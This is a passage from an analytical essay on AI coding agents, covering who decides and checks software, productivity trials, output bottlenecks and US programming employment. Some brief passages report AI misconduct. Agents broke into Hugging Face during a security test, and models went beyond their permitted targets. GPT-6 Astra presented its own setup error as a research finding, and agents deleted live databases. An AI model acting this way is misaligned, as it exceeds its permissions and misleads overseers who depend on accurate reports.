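This conclusion depends on how they divide the work into layers. Their scheme puts testing under delivery and specifying under deciding, but agents write and run tests and draft most of the documents in specification-driven development. AI is therefore already used in all three layers, and it could gradually take over more of the outer two, as it did the middle one.

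### Decisions that no longer give an advantage

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will hand more decisions to AI over time. But they argue that once AI can make a decision well, any competitor can use AI to make it just as well, so the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage. Companies then compete through higher-level decisions, which people make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

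For example, if agents can design a good cancel function for every online shop, no shop gains much by having a programmer design one. The owner might instead try to win customers by collecting unwanted parcels from their homes, which would require new software. Customers' expectations also rise. A developer of a product search engine, commenting on the essay in the two authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported that colleagues think the engine has "degraded". It works as well as before, but they now expect searches to take context into account.

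This is a good reason to expect that there will always be more to decide, but a weaker reason to expect that people will do the deciding. If an AI also made better choices than the owner about which services to offer, a shop that left those choices to a person would be at a disadvantage. Growing complexity doesn't guarantee people a role either, since it makes decisions harder for them too.

Moving up to higher-level decisions also leaves room for fewer people. A company makes thousands of decisions about how its software stores data but very few about what business it is in, and owners and product managers usually make those few. However capable AI becomes, people will still make some decisions because they depend on what someone wants, such as whether the owner prefers a small shop with loyal customers or a large one with more complaints.

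### How many people accountability requires

At the checking stage, people have to answer for what they deliver. Narayanan and Kapoor write that today's AI is so unreliable that a team shipping critical code without fully testing and understanding it would put itself and its customers at risk. They expect software engineers to become something like crane operators, controlling agents that do the heavy lifting.

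But one crane operator replaces many people carrying bricks, and only one person or company needs to take the blame for a failure. The shop already owes its customers the correct refund, whoever wrote the cancel function, and its owner may never have written any code. Accountability creates work for engineers only if someone has to understand the software well enough to prevent failures.

How much checking people have to do depends on how reliable the agents are. Suppose the agents make 200 changes a day and a person needs half an hour to check each one. Checking everything would take 100 hours a day, enough work for 12 or 13 people. If only one change in 20 needs a human check, one person can do the work in five hours. So the need for someone to be accountable may keep one engineer in the job regardless of what AI can do, but it won't keep the others if AI gets much better.

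The accountable person might not be an engineer. A designer who builds small tools without reading their code objected in the newsletter's comments that the argument works against the people making it. If AI handles the syntax and people supply the judgment and responsibility, then anyone who knows the subject and will answer for the result can make software. Another reader replied that knowing what software should do is different from knowing how to make it secure, robust and affordable to run, just as knowing everything about washing clothes and owning a superb 3D printer doesn't enable someone to build washing machines.

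The designer conceded much of this. Checking only how a tool behaves works for small, low-stakes programs, but not when the faults are hidden, as they often are in security, data integrity, or systems that many people use at once. The designer also pointed out that commercial hosting and login services now make many of these technical choices for their customers. That helps in common cases, but the standard choices often don't fit the needs of large companies.

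Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will let everyone program. They point out that Fortran, COBOL and SQL raised the same hope, and they think the barrier was always skilled judgment. They seem most likely to be right about software in which a fault can go unnoticed until it does damage.

### Whether companies can afford to keep people

Narayanan and Kapoor add that even if every technical barrier disappears, societies can choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy. They note that liability law and industry-specific rules already do much of this.

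Some people object that paying humans to stay in control will be too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories about unsupervised agents deleting a company's live database spread because such carelessness is still unusual enough to shock people. But the news doesn't cover companies that skip their checks and get away with it, or those whose faults nobody has found yet. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem, and call the lack of data on poorly supervised use of AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps.

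Whether competition punishes a company for keeping people depends on what their checks prevent. Let *C* be the cost of having a person check a change, *p* the amount by which the check lowers the probability of a serious failure, and *L* the loss from such a failure. The check pays for itself if

*C* < *p* × *L*

Suppose a check costs $50 and lowers the probability of failure by 0.1 percentage points, and a failure costs $100,000. The check is then worth $100, and a company that skips it loses money on average. If better agents shrink that reduction to 0.01 percentage points, the same check is worth $10, and companies that keep it will have higher costs than rivals that drop it.

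Law can change this result. If court-awarded damages raise the loss to $1 million, the check is worth $100 again. A legal requirement has a stronger effect, because no competitor under the same law can save money by dropping the check. But a law can more easily require an engineer to sign off on changes than to pay attention to them. An engineer who approves thousands of faultless changes may stop concentrating, like Bainbridge's operators, so the law could preserve the job while the skill it was meant to protect fades.

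The argument from choice is still a good answer to anyone who thinks full automation is inevitable. But we can't use it to predict what legislators and companies will choose, especially once human checks rarely find errors.

### Whether today's unreliability will last

By contrast, the claim that AI is too unreliable to trust is about capability and could quickly become outdated. Some kinds of failure have already become much rarer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

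This is a large improvement on one kind of failure, but the company that sells the model measured it. A score of zero also doesn't rule out failures. A model that never fails in 300 independent runs, for example, could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, which would be too high for an agent that makes 200 changes a day.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. They are probably also harder to catch. Anyone can reject a program that crashes, but a supervisor who doesn't know what a program should do will miss the fault if it competently does the wrong thing. If the remaining faults are of this kind, people may have fewer checks to do, and each may need more skill.

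### METR's tests of judgment

METR tried to measure this kind of weakness in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring the philosophical arguments. Kapoor told the magazine he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

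Designing an evaluation is a good test of the decide layer because the designer, like a programmer choosing what to test, has to work out what could go wrong and which result would reveal it. The finding would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of METR's own researchers' ideas turn out to be useful, because people have plenty of bad ideas too. Scoring arguments raises a different problem, because the only answer key is the opinions of people who have thought about them carefully. METR (2026) had used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. A model that disagrees with such ratings is probably, but not certainly, wrong.

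The models are getting better at designing evaluations too. METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be roughly acceptable without being one that METR would want to run. The ratings are also verbal, so they don't provide a growth rate to extrapolate. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

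### Epoch's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI tested models on its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and had to gather context and use tools as the staff do. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work, and would consider a task fit to automate only if a model met all of them.

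In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong reported results for six models. None met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A score of 65% doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To produce fully acceptable work half the time, it would have to meet each requirement about 93% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and the unmet ones may be harder. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

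GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their text output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced data would have passed. Someone had to ask whether the result came from the models or from the way GPT-6 Astra had set up the experiment.

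The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 could see many examples of Epoch's style but designed a cluttered graphic, while Epoch's designer drew a simple chart.

The standard is strict, though. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if a person had submitted them. But organizations often revise people's work, and METR's maintainers turned down some human-written code that their own projects had once accepted. The test also covers the work of only one research organization, and most of that work isn't software development.

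Its scores may also understate progress. Epoch removed a basic charting task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that AI has mastered, the average score could stay the same while AI takes over more of the staff's work.

### Why checkable work improves faster

These results fit the way developers train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For the function that works out how many boxes an order needs, a computer can score 1,000 attempts in seconds. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours.

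Many decisions take even longer to score. Suppose the shop's owner wants to know whether letting customers cancel after packing makes them more likely to return. If 30% return under the old rule and 32% under the new one, the shop would need about 8,400 customers under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The shop would wait months for a result that could train a model on only one decision and would leave out how the warehouse staff felt about unpacking boxes.

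METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found the same division inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, such as when rewriting an existing program or looking for security holes, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary.

Automating research takes more than a way to measure success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to discover a new training method for AI. The test compared the agents' methods with one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. A computer can measure how much a training method improves a model, yet the agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands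 of dollars' worth of computing time. When each attempt is an expensive experiment, an agent can't try thousands of ideas, so it has to be good at choosing which ones to test.

What developers choose to train for also matters. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, even though a computer can score those too. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on the benchmark's setup, in which models work without external tools. But it also had too little early data to rule out a change.

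One way developers could extend training to work that is harder to check is to break a judgment into a list of requirements, as Epoch did, and have another AI do the scoring. But models may learn to satisfy the list without doing the job well, and AI reviewers tend to miss the same problems as the models they review.

AI developers could also learn from users. Each time programmers interrupt an agent, reject its plan or rewrite its code, as those in Baumann and colleagues' study often did, they record a judgment of its work. This feedback covers the vague, local decisions that benchmarks leave out. It is less useful for problems that take time to appear, because a programmer who approves a badly designed change today gives it positive feedback.

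Skills learned on work that is easy to check may also carry over to judgment. The improvement in METR's verdict on evaluation design suggests that models are getting better at judgment, whether through transfer from coding and mathematics or through training on judgment itself. So the limit probably slows AI's improvement at deciding, and nobody has shown that it is permanent.

### The case that supervision is only a stage

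The best argument for full automation starts from the same bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If agents write code almost instantly, people account for nearly all of the remaining time and cost. That makes people essential for now, but it also gives companies a strong reason to replace them. As agents improve, human checks become less likely to find errors, and they will find even fewer if supervisors lose their skills through lack of practice.

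People who think this is happening can point to the best current agents. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". The same model misread its own experiment at Epoch, so even the best agents can evidently still need supervision.

AI research is a more ambitious test, because it requires constant decisions about what to try and whether to believe the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research, and has seen no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. If human judgment were a hard limit on automated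 work, one might expect to see that bottleneck in AI research.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to interpret it. Faster research also doesn't show that people have stopped directing it. A company whose researchers each supervise many agents could double its pace and still depend on those researchers.

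### The case that it will last

The best argument that deciding and checking can't be fully automated would hold even if AI became good at everything. People want software for their own purposes, and they often change their minds when they see the result. Better models can shorten this process, but the person whose wishes count has to take part.

Another reason to expect people to remain is that a customer who loses money wants someone to hold responsible, and an agent has no reputation or savings to lose. Naam also compared OpenAI's internal results from June to October with extrapolations of METR's chart, and found that AI is improving more slowly on real work than the benchmarks suggest. At that pace, supervisors may be needed for much longer than the benchmarks imply.

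These reasons make some people's jobs safer than others. The shop's owner will still decide how to treat customers, and may be legally responsible for every refund. An engineer who compares code with a specification is much more exposed to automation, since machines can already do a lot of that work once the specification is right. The programmer who notices that the cancellation rule doesn't cover gift cards is somewhere in between, and may no longer be needed for this once agents learn to ask the owner at the right moment.

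## From more code to more released software

As long as people do some of the deciding and checking, their time limits how much software a team can finish, however fast agents write code. Researchers have looked for this limit by timing developers on single tasks and by counting the software they release. So far, AI has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of released software.

### How much of the work is coding

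Narayanan and Kapoor give a range of 9% to 61% for the share of time developers spend writing code. The studies behind this wide range probably differ in whom they observed and what they counted as coding. If developers spend a share *s* of their time coding, then by Brooks's formula output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level, even if coding becomes instant.

| Share of time spent coding | Greatest possible output if coding becomes instant |
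|---|---|
| 9% | 1.10 times |
| 25% | 1.33 times |
| 35% | 1.54 times |
| 61% | 2.56 times |

Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. At 35%, a developer codes for 14 hours of a 40-hour week. If those 14 hours disappear, the same work takes 26 hours, so a full week produces 40/26, or 1.54, times as much. If coding only becomes twice as fast, a full week produces 1.21 times as much.

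The calculation assumes that AI doesn't change how long the other work takes. Agents that write tests and documents could shorten it, while poor code that reviewers have to send back would lengthen it. The calculation also assumes that projects need the same mix of coding and other work as before, although developers might switch to projects that are mostly coding.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) gives a formula that allows for such a switch. It uses the *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how easily one input can replace another in production. If coding becomes β times as fast and the elasticity between coding and other work is ε, output rises by a factor of

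((1 − *s*) + *s* β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

If coding takes 35% of the time and becomes ten times as fast, the effect on output depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of zero, the mix of coding and other work is fixed, and output rises to 1.46 times its original level. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to 4.15 times. Cunningham warns against assuming a constant elasticity when the time savings are large, so the second figure is only an illustration. But it shows that the limit of 1.54 depends on coding and other work being hard to substitute for each other.

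### METR's 2025 trial

In a well-known trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, AI didn't even make developers faster at their own tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

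Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

One participant, Domenic, maintains jsdom, a project with more than a million lines of code that imitates much of a web browser. Domenic found that the agents did not follow the project's style despite many examples in neighboring folders, and got stuck on simple jobs such as sorting file names. One AI-assisted task took over four hours instead of the estimated 30 minutes. On tasks without AI, Domenic simply wrote code for a familiar system. Working with AI was sometimes more engaging, which may be why it felt faster.

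The result is weak evidence about current agents, which are far better than the tools in the trial. Even in 2025 it applied best to people who knew a large code base extremely well. Domenic adds that participants worked on one task at a time, so the trial couldn't measure the benefit of running several agents in parallel. The developers' mistaken belief that they had saved time is still relevant because many later estimates rely on developers' own reports of their speed.

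### A speedup of −18%

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it published results from more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). It estimated "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%. For the new developers, the estimate was −4% (−15% to +9%).

METR measures the change in the time a task takes, so with a change of −18%, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 82 minutes with it. AI appeared to make these developers faster, though "speedup" followed by a negative number is easy to misread as a slowdown. Domenic's essay uses the reverse convention and gives the slowdown in the first trial as −40% to −2%.

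Developers who took 18% less time per task would finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. But both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) therefore objects to posts that presented the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes but doesn't help with the rest. AI then reduces the total time by 30%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the reduction measured in the trial will be only 11%.

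METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task took. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial provides only very weak evidence of how much more.

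### Later measurements of speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Speed can rise more than value because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a programmer at the online shop might use an agent to build a sales dashboard in an hour instead of two days. If the dashboard wasn't worth two days of work, nobody would have built it by hand, and the shop gains less than two days' worth of value. METR (2026) expects the gain in value to lie between the speedup on the tasks people would have done without AI and the speedup on the tasks they do now.

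Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's employees, who knew about the mistaken beliefs in the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

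The latest result avoids the problem of developers choosing their own tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script, which adapts an AI model to a new use. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help more, at least on a task with a clear measure of success. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps in total.

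### Following code to the release

A developer can finish tasks faster and still release no more software, for instance if the changes wait longer for a reviewer. Demirer and colleagues therefore measured every stage from lines of code to releases, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used GitHub Copilot. They identified users of other tools from public traces. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they treated a developer's first change to such a file as when they started using the tool.

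People often take up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, which would make almost any tool look good. To reduce this bias, the study matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Drawing the comparison group from a year earlier also kept out people who were using agents privately. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation was over.

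They also ran the same analysis on tools without AI. Developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker may have caused some of that increase, but even if all of it were bias, a bias of that size would explain only about a fifth of the 109% increase among users of agents.

The gains shrank on the way to a release:

| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Agents used alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
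|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

The combined figures are sums of the separate effects. For lines of code, 1 + 2.28 + 7.41 + 6.58 is about 17.3. No group of developers went through all three increases, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The combined figure for releases also leaves out agents working alone, because they can't release software themselves and their indirect effect was hard to isolate. The fairest comparison is within a single generation of tools. Developers who worked alongside agents changed 8.4 times as many lines as before but published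 only 1.2 times as many releases.

Part of the drop after the first row may be because agents write wordier code. But wordier code can't easily explain why commits doubled while releases rose by a fifth. Release counts may understate the growth in output, though, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix.

The percentages also give occasional programmers as much weight as very active ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined total rises only 11%. In the data, working alongside agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

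The release figures include only developers who had put out a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 12% of the agent users in the commit data. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly changed among users of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. The tools themselves may explain the difference, or Claude Code may have attracted developers who were better placed to benefit.

### More apps but no more use

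More releases are useful only if people want the software. Demirer and colleagues found that about 100,000 new iPhone apps were released in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before mid-2025. New browser extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play partly recovered after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

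The researchers then added up how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, counting downloads on Google Play and Chrome and ratings on the iPhone. The total didn't rise in any of the three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads grew from 18% to 31%.

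Demirer and colleagues say this rules out the possibility that the extra apps helped people find software that suited them better, which seems too strong. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, about a third more apps a month would reach ten ratings. Some of these could serve small groups that had no suitable app before.

The new apps may be worse, or people may have no extra time to try them. The researchers can't tell which, and they have barely a year of data on agents, so some apps may not have found their users yet. The stores also leave out software that companies build for themselves. If the online shop adds a cancel button to its website, for instance, no app store records the change.

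### Output inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers this missing part of the industry, using records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. It compares companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. These increases are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because the averages include engineers who didn't use the agents.

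Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that teams completed and put into service. The count rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Larger tasks could have hidden some of the growth, so the researchers used a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign of a change.

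They trace the gap between the increase in code and the smaller increase in finished software to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This suggests that agents left reviewers with more changes to read and more problems to find in them.

### Why eight times the code can give 1.26 times the output

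Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a *production function*, a formula for how much output comes from given inputs. At each stage, the output of the previous stage combines with the effort that people put into the current one. For a single stage that turns code into finished software, the formula is

output = (θ × code^ρ + (1 − θ) × effort^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort, θ is the weight on code, and both inputs start at 1. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3.

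Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and agents write eight times as much code, while people put in the same effort as before. Output is then

(0.5 × 8⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) = (0.001 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

The part of the sum that depends on code is now almost zero, so adding more code barely changes output. With unlimited code, output would be 0.5^(−1/3), which is also 1.26 to two decimal places. Doubling the code already gives 1.21, so most of the gain comes early.

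The elasticity makes a large difference:

| Elasticity | Output with eight times the code | Output with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.37 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 2.83 | unlimited |

A weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output fits the data better than equal weights, which keep the arithmetic simple. With that weight, a single stage could multiply output by at most 1.59. Written code goes through five more stages before a release, and each one absorbs part of the gain. For autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code, the formula predicts 9.1% more releases, close to the 10% that the researchers measured. Even unlimited code would raise the prediction only to about 9.5%.

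The formula fits well, but the researchers fitted two parameters to only five results, and they call the model highly stylized. They also assumed that the elasticity is the same at every stage. They based the estimate on autocomplete alone, because autocomplete affects only the first stage, so the 0.25 figure describes how developers worked in 2022.

The model also holds effort at the later stages fixed, which makes it stricter than the time-use calculation. A developer who no longer spends 35% of the week coding can use that time to review and test. In the example with equal weights, this would multiply effort at those stages by 1.54 and raise the ceiling from 1.26 to 1.94.

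### When agents review and release too

The ceiling on output rises once agents help with the later stages. In the same example, if agents made each hour of human review twice as productive, eight times the code would give 2.51 times the output. If a stage needed no human effort, it would no longer limit output.

The GitHub data suggest that this has begun. According to the fitted model, a tool that only wrote code could raise releases by at most about 9.5%, yet developers working alongside agents published 20% more releases. Agents working alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, probably because they prepare whole pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving toward the release, and that the gap between code and finished software may narrow.

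Their figures are also becoming dated, because the developers in the study started using agents before the end of 2025. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the increase in commits grew sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

Companies can also move the limit without better models. In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends smaller teams, with more people merging, releasing and maintaining software. Demirer also expects AI to clear many of the later bottlenecks, as long as the work doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. That is a large exception, since a reviewer at the shop needs to know how the warehouse handles cancelled orders. So how far the limit moves depends on whether agents can take over the deciding and checking.

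AI companies may be further along in turning more code into better products. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a measure of the finished product rather than lines of code. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to more complex work.

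## What has happened to programming jobs

If AI has so far increased the amount of finished software only modestly, employers shouldn't yet need far fewer programmers. US employment figures mostly fit this. The number of people in software jobs is still growing, though more slowly than before 2023, and companies have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

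### Programmers and software developers

News reports about programming jobs can show opposite trends because the US government counts programmers and software developers as separate occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes each on a page of its career handbook. According to *Computer Programmers*, programmers write, modify and test code, turning developers' designs into instructions a computer can follow. According to *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers analyze what users need, design the software and keep it working. Some of them also write code, but the handbook doesn't describe this as their main responsibility. At the online shop, a developer would work out the cancellation rule and a programmer would write the six lines of code.

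The number of programmers has been falling for years. Firsthand's *Computer Programmers*, a career guide that cites salaries from 2019, lists about 250,300. By 2024 there were 121,200. Developers numbered 1.7 million in 2025, and their median pay was $135,980, compared with $100,390 for programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is only speeding up an old trend, in which employers pay less and less for purely technical skills.

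The decline in programmers is weaker evidence that hand-coding is disappearing as a job than it looks, because the line between programmers and software developers is blurry. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) examined how people described their duties in a 2018 census survey. Many people classified by the Census Bureau as software developers said they wrote code, and by this measure developers ranked among the most programming-intensive occupations. Part of the decline in programmers may therefore reflect changes in how employers name the job and how statisticians classify it.

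The official forecasts also differ for developers and programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow 10% between 2025 and 2035, to 1,892,600, while total employment grows 3.5%. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which republishes the bureau's figures, lists a 7.3% decline for programmers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has lowered its forecast for developer jobs twice. It expected growth of 17.9% for 2023 to 2033 (BLS, 2025) and 15.8% for 2024 to 2034 (BLS, 2026). Its count of developer jobs rose by 1.5% between 2023 and 2025, less than the roughly 3.3% that steady growth toward 17.9% would have produced.

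Even the lower forecast is weak evidence that the occupation is safe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, so it leaves out the much faster progress that worries people most. It warns that the bureau's methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" in that case.

### Slower growth since 2022

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied a broader group they call "coders". These are workers in the occupations where programming skill matters most, including developers, programmers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists. They make up about 3.7% of US employment, or 5.8 million people. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 1% a year from then until early 2026.

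Crane and Soto tested whether coder employment had slowed only because the industries that employ coders had slowed. They calculated how many coders there would have been if their numbers had grown at the same rate as other jobs in each industry. If banks employed 2% more people in other jobs, for example, the calculation assumed that they would employ 2% more coders too. Relative to this benchmark, coder employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before. Occupations that AI hardly affects mostly showed no such change.

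Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs from the economy, because many of these people would have found work in other occupations, some of which may now involve more coding.

The estimate depends somewhat on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The timing is also unclear. The gap widened substantially only in mid-2024, which would make sense if companies waited to see how good the tools became. But a statistical test for sudden changes put the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Crane and Soto suspect the test failed to separate the effect of AI from that of the end of the pandemic.

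ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The decline is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth in the government's survey. ADP handles payrolls for only some employers, so the government survey is probably the better guide to the national total.

### Fewer openings for young workers

ADP's records are more useful for comparing groups of workers because they cover millions of people every month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a fixed set of companies that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and tracked employment by age.

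Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs young workers held in the exposed occupations at the start, they held 89 at the end, instead of the 110 they would have held if employment there had kept pace with the other groups. This 19% gap was up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%.

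These figures cover all exposed occupations, including customer service. For programming, Sivan, summarizing the August 2025 version of the study in a newsletter, reports that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025.

Companies made this adjustment by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. Workers aged 22 to 25 became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the jobs most exposed to AI. After 2022, however, hiring in those jobs fell behind hiring in less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two other studies that found fewer people entering junior jobs, though a third, from California, suggests that layoffs have risen among exposed workers with degrees.

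An occupation can shrink quickly without layoffs if employers stop replacing people who leave. According to WageDex, US employers will have about 95,300 openings for software developers each year, 82% of them to replace people who change occupation or stop working. That is about 78,000 people, so if none were replaced, the occupation would shrink by 4.5% a year. Nearly all of the loss would fall on people trying to enter the occupation, which is why employment can look healthy to a senior programmer and terrible to a graduate. It would also leave fewer people with the experience to supervise agents later.

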